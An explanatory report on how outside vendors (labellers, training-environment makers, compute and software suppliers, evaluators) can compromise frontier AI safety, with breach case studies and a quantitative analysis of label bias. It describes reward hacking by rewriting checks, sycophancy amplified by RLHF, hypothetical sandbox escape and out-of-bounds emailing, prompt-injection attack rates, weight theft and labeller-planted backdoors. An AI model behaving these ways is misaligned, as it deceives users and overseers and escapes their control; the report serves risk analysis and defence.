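# Outside contractors and suppliers whose failures could compromise frontier AI safety

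## Which outsiders a frontier model depends on

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies that develop these models are called labs for short, and the best known are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google. Labs rely on vendors, which are outside organisations that supply labour, software, computing or testing. Some vendors hire people to write and rank the examples a model learns from, others own the chips it runs on, and others test it for dangerous abilities before its public release. A vendor's own supplier is called a fourth party if it has no contract with the lab, and the lab may not know about it.

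A lapse is a failure to do what a role requires, whether by error, neglect or intent. The harm a lapse can do depends on what the vendor can access or alter. The most important things for safety are the training signal (the information that steers a model's behaviour during training), the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), live access to a running model, and test results.

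This section follows Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, from raw data to release because the company published a long account of how it trained and tested the model. OpenAI's documents on GPT-6 Astra, a rival model released the same week, fill some of the gaps in that account.

### Pretraining

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model's weights determine those probabilities. In pretraining, the lab's software runs a passage through the model, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can produce fluent prose and working code, but it is not yet an assistant and may continue a question with more questions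 instead of answering it.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 was trained on data from the public internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic text generated by other AI models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a fuller list, in a form that EU law requires. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), private datasets from unnamed third parties, and synthetic data that came partly from third-party models.

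Suppliers of this raw material can influence the training signal only through data that the lab then filters. They need no access to the model or its weights.

### Human feedback and practice tasks

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Data-labelling contractors, whom labs usually hire through a vendor, do part of this work by writing, ranking or checking training examples. Anthropic works with them through what it calls data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. In preference selection, a worker reads two or more answers and picks the best one. The lab can then train a second model, called the reward model, on these choices and use its scores to steer further training.

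In adversarial testing, workers try to provoke the model into doing something it should refuse, which requires exchanging messages with a running model. Labelling contractors may therefore have live access to a model as well as influence over the training signal. Since their feedback goes into training, the model may be one the lab has not yet released.

The public can learn little about who does this work. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures, Anthropic stated that it gets human-made data from its own teams and from "a variety of third party data generation vendors". It withheld the rest as proprietary and received no points on the question. OpenAI likewise credits "our vendors" without naming them, though it says that experienced professionals helped create examples of real office work.

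AI models also supply some of the feedback. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report listed internal models that score preferences for reinforcement learning. Such scores may dilute a bad batch of human labels, but they may also repeat its errors many times if the scoring model learned from that batch.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from a reward model or from a training environment, which is a practice task with an automatic score. A simple environment might contain a faulty program and award a point when the program passes every check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with teaching the company's models to reason at length before they answer, try different strategies and recognise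 their mistakes.

An automatic score measures only what its author thought to measure. In the example above, a model that rewrites the checks earns the same point as a model that repairs the program. Earning a high score without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that defective environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. The defects are tasks that allow cheating and tasks that nobody could solve without it. This finding covers only Anthropic's own models. Anthropic does not present cheating as the only cause, and it does not separate environments it bought from those it built.

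Labs buy reinforcement learning environments. Epoch AI, a research group, describes environments as central to how labs now train, and cites a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. In Inside Telecom's *RL Environments Ambition the Rise of Agentic AI Companies*, the venture investor Jennifer Li says that all the big labs build environments in-house but also look to outside vendors because the work is so complex. The article names the start-ups Mechanize and Prime Intellect, and two established data-labelling firms, Mercor and Surge. An environment maker can affect a model without access to its weights, because it writes the rule that decides which behaviour earns a reward.

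### Computing and software

Both stages of training, and serving the finished model to customers, need enormous numbers of specialised chips. Most of those chips belong to compute providers, the outside companies that own or run the chips, data centres or cloud services on which a lab trains or serves its models. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) went through the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering and found three main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, plus a series of deals with SpaceX that began in May 2026. Anthropic has written software that spreads its work across four families of chip, which makes it less dependent on any one supplier but also means that several outside companies house machines that do its most sensitive work.

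Anthropic has also begun to set up data centres under the name Anthropic Direct, but these still depend on outsiders. Forlini reports that partner companies will find the land, power and buildings and keep managing the sites, while Anthropic leases capacity from them for $125.2 billion over five years.

This role is sensitive because the weights have to be on the machines that run the model. Weights are files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's permission. The lab cannot see how the stolen copy is used or switch it off. Anthropic lists six categories of weight theft, and several directly involve outsiders: supply-chain attacks, physical attacks, and compromise of cloud infrastructure. Because the files run to several terabytes, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which makes a theft slower and easier to notice. It also requires a second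 employee's approval for access. As of February 2026, Anthropic aimed these protections at most non-state attackers and put the most capable national agencies out of scope. RAND, a research organisation, grades such protection on a five-step scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5. OpenAI encrypts the checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra, which are saved copies of its weights.

Every stage relies on software from outside suppliers. A lab's engineers use outside programs to log in, write code, move data and manage chips, and many of these programs can read the passwords and digital keys on the machines where they run. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with a product that the victim already trusts and lets the victim install it. Anthropic allows only pre-approved software to run on employees' devices, which is a good defence against unknown programs but a weaker one against an approved program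 whose maker has let something harmful into an update.

Contracts are the other safeguard. Anthropic publishes its rules for suppliers on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices. Vendors that store or process its data, or host its infrastructure, must maintain a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certificates. All suppliers must apply standards equivalent to Anthropic's code of conduct across their own supply chains. Anthropic relies on this clause to reach its fourth parties, the suppliers of its suppliers, so the clause's effect depends on how well each vendor enforces it.

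### Safeguards, testing and release

Training gives a model some tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Labs also use safeguard classifiers, which are separate, often small models that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic trains its main classifiers on synthetic examples that it generates from a written list of rules, and a newer version also reads the model's internal signals. The company pays outsiders to look for holes in its classifiers through HackerOne, a firm that runs programs rewarding people for finding security flaws.

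The September release shows how much depends on this outer layer. Anthropic explains that Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it offers only to vetted users, have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, above all in biology and cybersecurity. Someone who stole the weights of Fable 5.1 would therefore also have Mythos 5.1.

Before releasing a model, a lab evaluates what it can do and how it behaves. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 itself, but it also uses evaluation contractors, which are outside bodies that test a model for a lab, paid or unpaid. Anthropic names three: METR, an independent organisation that studies what AI systems can do on their own, and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Outside testers normally reach the model through an API, which lets their software send requests to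 the lab's software and receive answers, and they never hold the weights.

Some outsiders have access to a more dangerous version of the model than any ordinary customer. A classifier that blocks hacking requests would also hide how well the model can hack, so Anthropic reduces the safeguards for cybersecurity evaluators and for a subset of early-access partners. These tests need a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the model away from other systems, which the evaluator often builds and runs. In that case, the model runs on machines that the lab controls, and the evaluator's machines carry out its commands. The evaluator is then responsible for containment, which means keeping the model and the effects of its actions inside the systems the model is allowed to use.

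Developers use these results when deciding on safeguards. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability on the company's own scale, and strengthened its protections accordingly. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could help a person with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one, and it gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as the previous model. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, ran 1,810 attacks in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions meant to hijack the model. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody can check such a figure by inspecting the model, so its value depends on how carefully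 the tester worked.

At release, the compute providers also become distributors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services. Anthropic screens its own services for images of child sexual abuse and leaves these partners to maintain their own screening.

### Four kinds of safety failure

A lapse by any of these outsiders can become a safety failure in four ways.

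- The training signal is wrong, and the model learns behaviour that nobody intended. Hypothetically: labellers in a hurry approve confident answers without checking them, and the model learns to bluff.
- Weights, access or secrets leak to people who should not have them. Hypothetically: a data-centre employee copies the weights and sells them to a criminal group, which runs the model with no classifier in front of it.
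- Containment fails, and the model acts on systems outside its limits. Hypothetically: a practice task includes a working email account, and the model writes to real strangers to complete the exercise.
- A test gives the wrong answer about danger. Hypothetically: an evaluator's software stops each attempt too early, a capable model looks harmless, and the lab releases it with light safeguards.

One lapse can cause two of these at once. For example, a gap in a sandbox may let the model escape, and may also let it find the answers to the test, which invalidates the test result.

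| Role | What it can touch | Safety failures it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling firms | Training signal; live access to models | Wrong training signal; leaked access |
| Makers of training environments | Training signal, through the automatic score; the setting in which the model practises | Wrong training signal; failed containment |
| Software suppliers | Computers of labs and vendors, with the passwords and keys on them | Leaked weights, access or secrets; failed containment |
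| Compute providers | Machines that hold and run the weights | Leaked weights |
| Evaluation contractors | Live access, sometimes with reduced safeguards; the test sandbox; test results | Wrong test result; failed containment; leaked access |

Vendors can also cause ordinary business harm that doesn't affect AI safety. If a labelling firm loses its workers' passport scans and bank details, the workers may suffer badly, but no model becomes more dangerous. The same is true if a rival learns a lab's prices or product plans. Much of what Forlini found in Anthropic's prospectus is business risk of this kind. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, but they also compete with it, invest in it and buy from it. The company warns investors that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first or learn about its business from its orders. A leak's content, rather than its size, determines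 whether it is a safety failure like the theft of a single key that opens a restricted model, or a commercial loss like the theft of a customer list.

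## 2013 to 2023: what other industries learned about vendor risk

Banks, retailers and government agencies relied on vendors long before AI labs existed, and the audits and certificates that Anthropic now asks of its suppliers come from their practices. Two break-ins did much to shape those practices. In 2013, attackers broke into a retailer through a minor contractor. A second attack, discovered in 2020, reached thousands of organisations through an update to software they trusted.

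### Target

Target, one of the largest US retailers, gave a network login to Fazio Mechanical Services, a small refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania. *Statement on Target data breach by HVAC vendor Fazio Mechanical Services* (Dissent, 2014) reprints the contractor's explanation that it used the connection only for billing, contracts and project management, and never to control Target's equipment.

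The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) gives a detailed public account of the breach. Committee staff based it on press reports and outside analyses, before Target had finished its own investigation. Attackers used infected emails to steal a password from Fazio, a Target contractor, at least two months before they stole the customer data. Fazio reportedly used a free anti-malware program that did not scan in real time, and Target rarely required minor contractors to prove their identity with anything more than a password. The staff could not establish how the intruders got from the edge of Target's network to the cash registers. The intruders took 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers. Target's security software raised urgent alerts while they were installing the programs that carried the data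 out, but nobody acted on the alerts. Target learned of the theft from the Department of Justice.

Days after the breach became public, Target hired Verizon to probe its network. According to Krebs on Security's *Inside Target Corp., Days After 2013 Breach* (2015), Verizon found that nothing inside the network would have stopped an intruder from reaching every register in every store. A second login factor for contractors might have kept the thieves out, and a barrier between the supplier systems and the registers could have contained them.

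Buyers learned from the case to ask which systems a vendor's login can access, even when the vendor's work is minor. In a 2017 settlement with 47 states and the District of Columbia, Target paid $18.5 million and agreed to separate card data from the rest of its network and tighten access, including with two-factor authentication.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reconstructed the attack on the company from public information. According to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds, practised altering Orion, and from February 2020 hid code in files that became part of Orion's updates. SolarWinds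 unknowingly sent compromised updates to nearly 18,000 customers, which gave the intruders a way into their networks. The intruders then exploited a smaller group of valuable targets, including federal agencies. FireEye, a security firm, noticed an intrusion in its own systems in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) dates the first entry to as early as January 2019, so the intruders may have had almost two years before FireEye noticed them.

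The customers at risk were those who had followed standard security advice and installed their updates. Only SolarWinds could have protected the process that produced the update. Customers could still have limited the damage by blocking the Orion server's open access to the internet, which the intruders needed to use their backdoor.

Few federal agencies had basic practices in place for managing risk from technology suppliers. In *Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks*, D'Souza (2021) told Congress how 23 civilian agencies had scored on seven such practices. Six agencies had a process for reviewing suppliers before buying, three had procedures to detect compromised products before use, and none had a process for assessing supply-chain risk across the whole agency.

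A presidential order on cybersecurity made how vendors write software a federal concern in May 2021. In September 2022, the White House budget office, OMB, required software makers to attest to secure development practices before agencies used their products. A standard form for this was released in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

OMB withdrew the mandate on January 23, 2026. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB's complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Agencies may still use the form. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government, because each agency can now set its own demands.

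### The vendor-risk cycle

Organisations that manage vendors well repeat the same steps for as long as the relationship lasts. Three documents describe them.

- The first is guidance that the OCC (the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks) issued in 2023 with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It is not binding, but examiners review how banks manage their vendors. The agencies proposed a shorter replacement in September 2026 and will withdraw the 2023 text when the new one is final. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) gives December 16 as the new deadline for comments.
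- SP 800-161 comes from NIST, the US standards institute. Its full title is NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations*, and it covers everything from an organisation's overall strategy down to risk assessments of single products. NIST revised it in May 2022 in response to the 2021 order. The current version, from November 2024, adds clarifications on matters such as software bills of materials, which are lists of the components inside a program.
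- The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, is binding law. Since January 2025 it has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU, and it covers their suppliers of information technology.

The cycle starts with a list of vendors, ranked by the harm each could do. Under the 2023 guidance, an activity is critical if a vendor's failure could expose the bank to significant risk, or if the activity significantly affects customers or the bank's finances. Critical activities get the closest oversight. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that the proposed text would drop this category, have banks weigh the size and likelihood of harm instead, and let them leave low-risk relationships such as office support out of a detailed inventory. A refrigeration contractor might well be left off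 such a list. DORA requires a register of every contract for technology services, which would also omit a refrigeration contractor. To avoid Target's mistake, a lab therefore has to list every vendor with a login, whatever it sells.

Before signing a contract, the buyer examines the vendor's finances, key staff, security programme and subcontractors. It may also ask for the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. If a vendor refuses to answer, the OCC and its partners advise a bank to record what it could not learn, then find other evidence, add its own controls or choose another vendor. Even regulated banks find it hard to get this information. Campbell (2026) reported in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* that regulators think the companies running banks' central account systems are sometimes not very transparent with their customers.

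The contract can then give the buyer a right to audit the vendor and its relevant subcontractors, require the buyer's consent before the vendor passes work on, and make the vendor liable for what its subcontractors do. The US agencies also warn against performance measures that reward volume or speed without regard for accuracy, which matters for any vendor whose product is human judgement. A small customer may be unable to get such terms from a very large vendor, but the agencies suggest that banks can sometimes do better by negotiating as a group. DORA leaves less to negotiation. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must let the customer and its regulator inspect and audit the provider. Under both systems, the bank remains responsible for work it outsources.

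Limits on a vendor's access protect the buyer even after the vendor has failed, whether through dishonesty or incompetence. Each vendor login should give access only to the systems needed for the work, require a second factor and expire when the work ends. Vendor software should likewise have only the connections and privileges it needs. These limits would have helped in both of the cases above.

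Banks monitor a vendor for the life of the contract. They read performance and audit reports, visit the vendor, and test their own controls and sometimes the vendor's directly. A change of key staff, a new subcontractor, weakening finances or a repeated audit finding calls for a closer look. Someone also has to respond to the findings, as Target's unanswered alerts showed.

A vendor that suffers a breach should tell its customers quickly. Under the 2023 guidance, the contract sets when and how it must do so, and the vendor's notice typically includes an estimate of the effects and its planned response. Some banks and vendors rehearse this together. Because a breach may start further down the chain, organisations should make their main contractors pass incident-handling duties on to their own suppliers, according to a passage of SP 800-161 quoted in Mitratech's *NIST and Cybersecurity Supply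 Chain Risk Management*. DORA also requires financial firms to report a major incident to their regulator within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Notification clauses help only if the vendor knows that something is wrong, and SolarWinds learned of its breach from a victim.

The last step is the exit, which the buyer should plan before it needs one. The vendor returns or destroys the buyer's data, the buyer closes every connection and account, and another supplier or the buyer's own staff take over the work. DORA requires written and tested exit plans for services that support critical or important functions. A buyer without a realistic alternative has little leverage at any earlier step because it cannot credibly threaten to leave.

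### What certificates attest

Most buyers cannot inspect every vendor themselves, so they rely on reports from outside auditors. Two are common in the technology industry.

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report is an accounting firm's opinion on a vendor's controls. Every report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report concerns the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests samples to see whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months. The vendor decides which of its systems the report covers and may leave out its own suppliers.

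ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To earn the certificate, a company must identify its risks, choose controls for them, justify leaving out any control listed in the standard, and keep reviewing the results. An accredited body audits the company, returns for yearly checks, and renews the certificate every three years. The certificate applies to a stated scope, which can be the whole company or a single office.

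Both documents are evidence that a company manages security in an orderly way, but they do not guarantee that its systems have no holes, and they do not cover the quality of its work. A labelling firm could hold both while its workers approve answers they have not read, and an evaluator could hold both and still measure a model's abilities wrongly. The 2023 guidance therefore advises banks to check whether a report's scope and results are relevant to the activity they are buying.

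It is harder to establish whether certificates predict breaches. Target's finance chief testified that the company was certified in September 2013 as compliant with the payment-card industry's security standard, and Senate Commerce Committee staff date the break-in to November 12. The case shows that a certified company can be badly exposed, but not how often this happens. Measuring that would require comparing breaches at similar companies with and without a certificate, and the data are poor because SOC 2 reports usually circulate under confidentiality agreements and many breaches never become public. Companies that seek certificates also tend to hold more valuable data, which attracts more attacks, so a simple comparison could make certificates look useless or harmful even if they help.

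Questionnaires are weaker evidence still, since the vendor answers for itself and its customer can seldom check. The federal attestation form was in effect a very large questionnaire. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner, who heads the software-security group SAFECode, disputes that the form was a heavy burden. He writes that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the underlying standard. That is a fair answer to the complaint about burden, but it does not address OMB's other complaint, that the process was unproven, because a form that good vendors pass easily is useful only if bad vendors fail it or improve in order to pass.

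Regulators are still looking for a better way for banks to share vendor checks. Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) describes a plan for an independent body that would help certify whether bank vendors meet federal guidelines. One careful examination could replace hundreds of superficial ones, but if the body missed a flaw, every bank that relied on its certification would miss it too.

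### Many vendors and shared vendors

Suppose a lab has 40 vendors, each with a 2% chance of a serious lapse in a given year. The 2% is an illustrative figure. Suppose also that the lapses are independent, so that one makes another neither more nor less likely. Each vendor then has a 98% chance of a clean year, and the chance that all 40 have one is 0.98 multiplied by itself 40 times:

0.98^40 ≈ 0.446

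The chance of at least one serious lapse is the remainder:

1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 0.554, or about 55%

A lab with 40 good vendors, each with a 2% chance of a serious lapse in a given year, should still expect at least one lapse in most years, since the combined chance is about 55%. Cutting the number of vendors to 20 lowers that to 33%, and halving each vendor's risk to 1% does almost the same. Ranking vendors by what they can access helps the lab direct its effort. If only five of the 40 can touch the model weights, the training signal or the test results, the chance of a lapse among those five is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%.

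In practice, lapses are rarely independent. Several of the 40 may use the same cloud service or login software, and a flaw there would affect them all at once. This dependence makes a year without any lapse more likely than the formula implies, but it also means more lapses in a bad year.

The effect is clearest across an industry. Suppose four labs each need a vendor for the same task. They can hire four separate vendors or share one. Each vendor again has a 2% yearly chance of a serious lapse, which harms all its customers.

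| Chance in one year | Four separate vendors | One shared vendor |
|---|---|---|
| A particular lab suffers | 2% | 2% |
| At least one lab suffers | 7.8% | 2% |
| All four labs suffer | 1 in 6.25 million | 2% |

Each lab's own risk is the same in both columns, as is the average number of labs harmed per year, so a lab that looks only at its own risk would miss the difference in the worst case. One lapse at a shared vendor is enough to cause a failure at all four labs, whereas with separate vendors it would take four independent lapses (0.02^4). This is concentration risk, the danger that many organisations fail together because they depend on the same supplier. It arises whenever labs share a cloud, a software product or an evaluator.

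Sharing a vendor also has advantages. A large vendor can afford better security than four small ones, and when one customer finds a problem the others can benefit, as SolarWinds' other customers did after FireEye discovered the breach. But better security only partly offsets the risk of relying on one vendor. If the shared vendor were four times as safe, with a 0.5% yearly chance of a lapse, all four labs would still fail together about 31,000 times as often as with separate vendors.

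No single customer can manage this risk, because none can see whom its competitors use. The 2023 US guidance deals mainly with the narrower problem of one bank that depends on a single provider for several activities. DORA also covers the industry-wide problem. European supervisors collect the registers of contracts from financial firms, identify the technology providers most critical to the sector, and supervise those directly. They can inspect a provider, issue recommendations and fine it if it refuses to cooperate. Their first list, published in November 2025, names 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also supply Anthropic. But the supervisors' task is to keep European finance running, which does not include protecting a lab's model weights on those companies' machines.

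## From 2017: data labellers and the training signal

Labs hire labelling firms for their workers' judgement, which a computer security certificate does not assess. That judgement began to matter for safety once labs trained models on it, using a method that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI lab, published in 2017.

### Learning from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour they cannot define in a rule. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this ability to train programs that played Atari video games or moved simulated robots. Contractors read a short description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, and picked the better clip, usually within five seconds. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the program learned to raise its score from that model. Most of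 the tasks needed no more than five hours of human feedback, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The second model was an early reward model. Its output is a score, r, but labellers only say which answer they prefer, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(labeller prefers A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

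The predicted probability of a choice depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. If 80% of labellers choose A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 0.80/0.20, or about 1.39. The formula implies that labellers almost never make mistakes when one option is far better. Christiano and colleagues thought people would still make some mistakes in such cases, so they also assumed a 10% chance that a person had answered at random.

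OpenAI later used the method on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the labelling firm Scale AI, selecting them with a screening test (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The contractors wrote sample answers, then ranked sets of four to nine model answers to the same prompt. The reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts. Labellers preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times its size.

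A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one careless ranking puts up to 36 related errors into the data. Ouyang and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they shuffled all the pairs and the reward model overfitted, learning quirks of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. They solved the overfitting by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Another group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test and whose choices were not used in training, agreed 77.3% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. If every pair had a right answer and all disagreement came from independent mistakes, 72.6% agreement would mean that each labeller was wrong about 16% of the time (0.836² + 0.164² ≈ 0.726). Some of the disagreement was surely a matter of taste, so the real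 error rate was probably lower.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested how much the choice of labeller mattered. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and had the models predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose choices had been in the training data, so swapping one labeller for another changed little. But all the labellers had passed the same test and followed the same instructions, so the experiment could not reveal a bias they shared. The researchers wrote that the method aligned the model with a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than with human values in general.

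### Random error and shared bias

Suppose 80% of people truly prefer answer A to answer B, and that careless clicking flips 15% of the labels at random. A receives the unflipped votes of its supporters and the flipped votes of its opponents:

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71

A still wins, with 71%. The best-fitting gap in scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90 but keeps the right sign. Flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies the winner's lead over 50% by 1 − 2e, which here cuts it from 30 points to 21. The lead stays positive at any random error rate below 50%, so with enough data a reward model can still recover the right order.

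Real data sets are finite, and careless labelling does harm training. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested several training methods on preference data with a growing share of flipped labels. The standard methods quickly got worse at telling good answers from bad, while methods designed to expect flipped labels held up better.

Bias that many labellers share works differently. Suppose only 40% of people truly prefer a flattering answer to a frank one, but a fraction f of labellers always choose the flattering answer, whatever its merits. The others vote as people in general would. The flattering answer's share is then:

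f + (1 − f) × 0.40 = 0.40 + 0.60f

The share of labels favouring flattery passes 50% once f exceeds one sixth, or about 17%. The reward model then learns to score flattery higher, although most people disagree. Random flips alone could never cause this.

| Share of labellers or labels affected | Flattering answer's share if errors are random | Flattering answer's share if affected labellers always choose it |
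|---|---|---|
| 5% | 41% | 43% |
| 10% | 42% | 46% |
| 15% | 43% | 49% |
| 20% | 44% | 52% |
| 30% | 46% | 58% |

Mistakes that labellers share are worse than careless ones, because collecting more labels from the same people reduces random error but reinforces shared mistakes in the reward model.

Further training can then magnify the mistake, because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) steers the model towards whatever answers score highest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this step for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them when they need correction. To a first approximation, training makes a model agree more if, among the answers it already tends to give, those that endorse the user's view score higher on average than the rest. Even a slight preference for agreement among labellers can therefore lead the model to agree regularly.

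### Whether labellers reward flattery

There is good evidence that data labellers sometimes favour answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined preference data that Anthropic had published. The researchers described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as truthfulness, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature influenced the labeller's choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of that choice, but labellers also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

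A later study suggests the effect is smaller and less uniform. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) objected that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They had an AI grader judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They then measured the gap between how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and how often it was the less agreeable one.

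| Data set | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowd workers imagining that they had made the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users voting between two models | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a project on diverse values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

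Ties were the most common result in all three, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. This weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people like flattery. In the example above, f depends on whom a lab asks and what it asks them, and Chatbot Arena's result on invalid moral claims suggests that f can be large. The figures depend on the AI grader, which matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items, and they describe public data sets rather than the private ones that labs now use.

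Replacing people with an AI judge does not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model against automated judges whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained against judges instructed to play those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that it can happen, but not how often it does.

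### Labellers who use chatbots

Workers who earn a fixed fee for a piece of writing can save effort by having a chatbot write it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, looked for this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They offered $1 for a 100-word summary of a medical abstract and received 46 summaries from 44 workers. They then trained a detector on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed and on others that ChatGPT had produced. It attributed between 33% and 46% of the new summaries to a chatbot, depending on the confidence threshold. Records of the workers' keystrokes supported the estimate, because the detector classified all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything as human-written. The sample was small, though, and chatbots are especially good at summarising.

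In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the test on Prolific, a website that caters to researchers, and again estimated that about a third of workers used chatbots. In a second experiment with 720 workers, they asked some people not to use a chatbot and showed them the text as an image so that they could not copy it. Estimated use fell from 28% to 16%. The chatbot summaries kept more of the essential keywords than the human ones but were more alike. A firm that checks only the quality of each piece of work would therefore tend to approve the chatbot summaries.

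Later measurements vary widely. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk, with about 50 people on each. They suspected chatbot use in 8% of responses on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk, based on pasting and participants' own admissions, but could not confirm who had used a chatbot. On MTurk, 41% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some may have been working together. Every participant had an approval rating above 98%, so high ratings did not prevent these problems. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on MTurk, suspected chatbot use fell, but 29% of responses were now useless, such as a bare "yes" to an open question.

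Buyers of this work often cannot tell whether workers used a chatbot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written text from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed chatbot use. The rate was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers were missing it. Six of the 44 had kept the suspect text in their data without marking it.

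None of these studies measured the people who rank answers for frontier labs, and choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing one. But the temptation to use a chatbot still exists, and the effect could be worse than losing some human variety. Mistakes partly cancel out when labellers work alone, but not when they paste the same question into the same chatbot and all make the same mistake. If that chatbot favours pleasing answers, the labellers who use it are the fraction f in the example above, and a sixth of the workforce could be enough to reverse the result.

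### Deliberate corruption

A dishonest labeller could also try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual word. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

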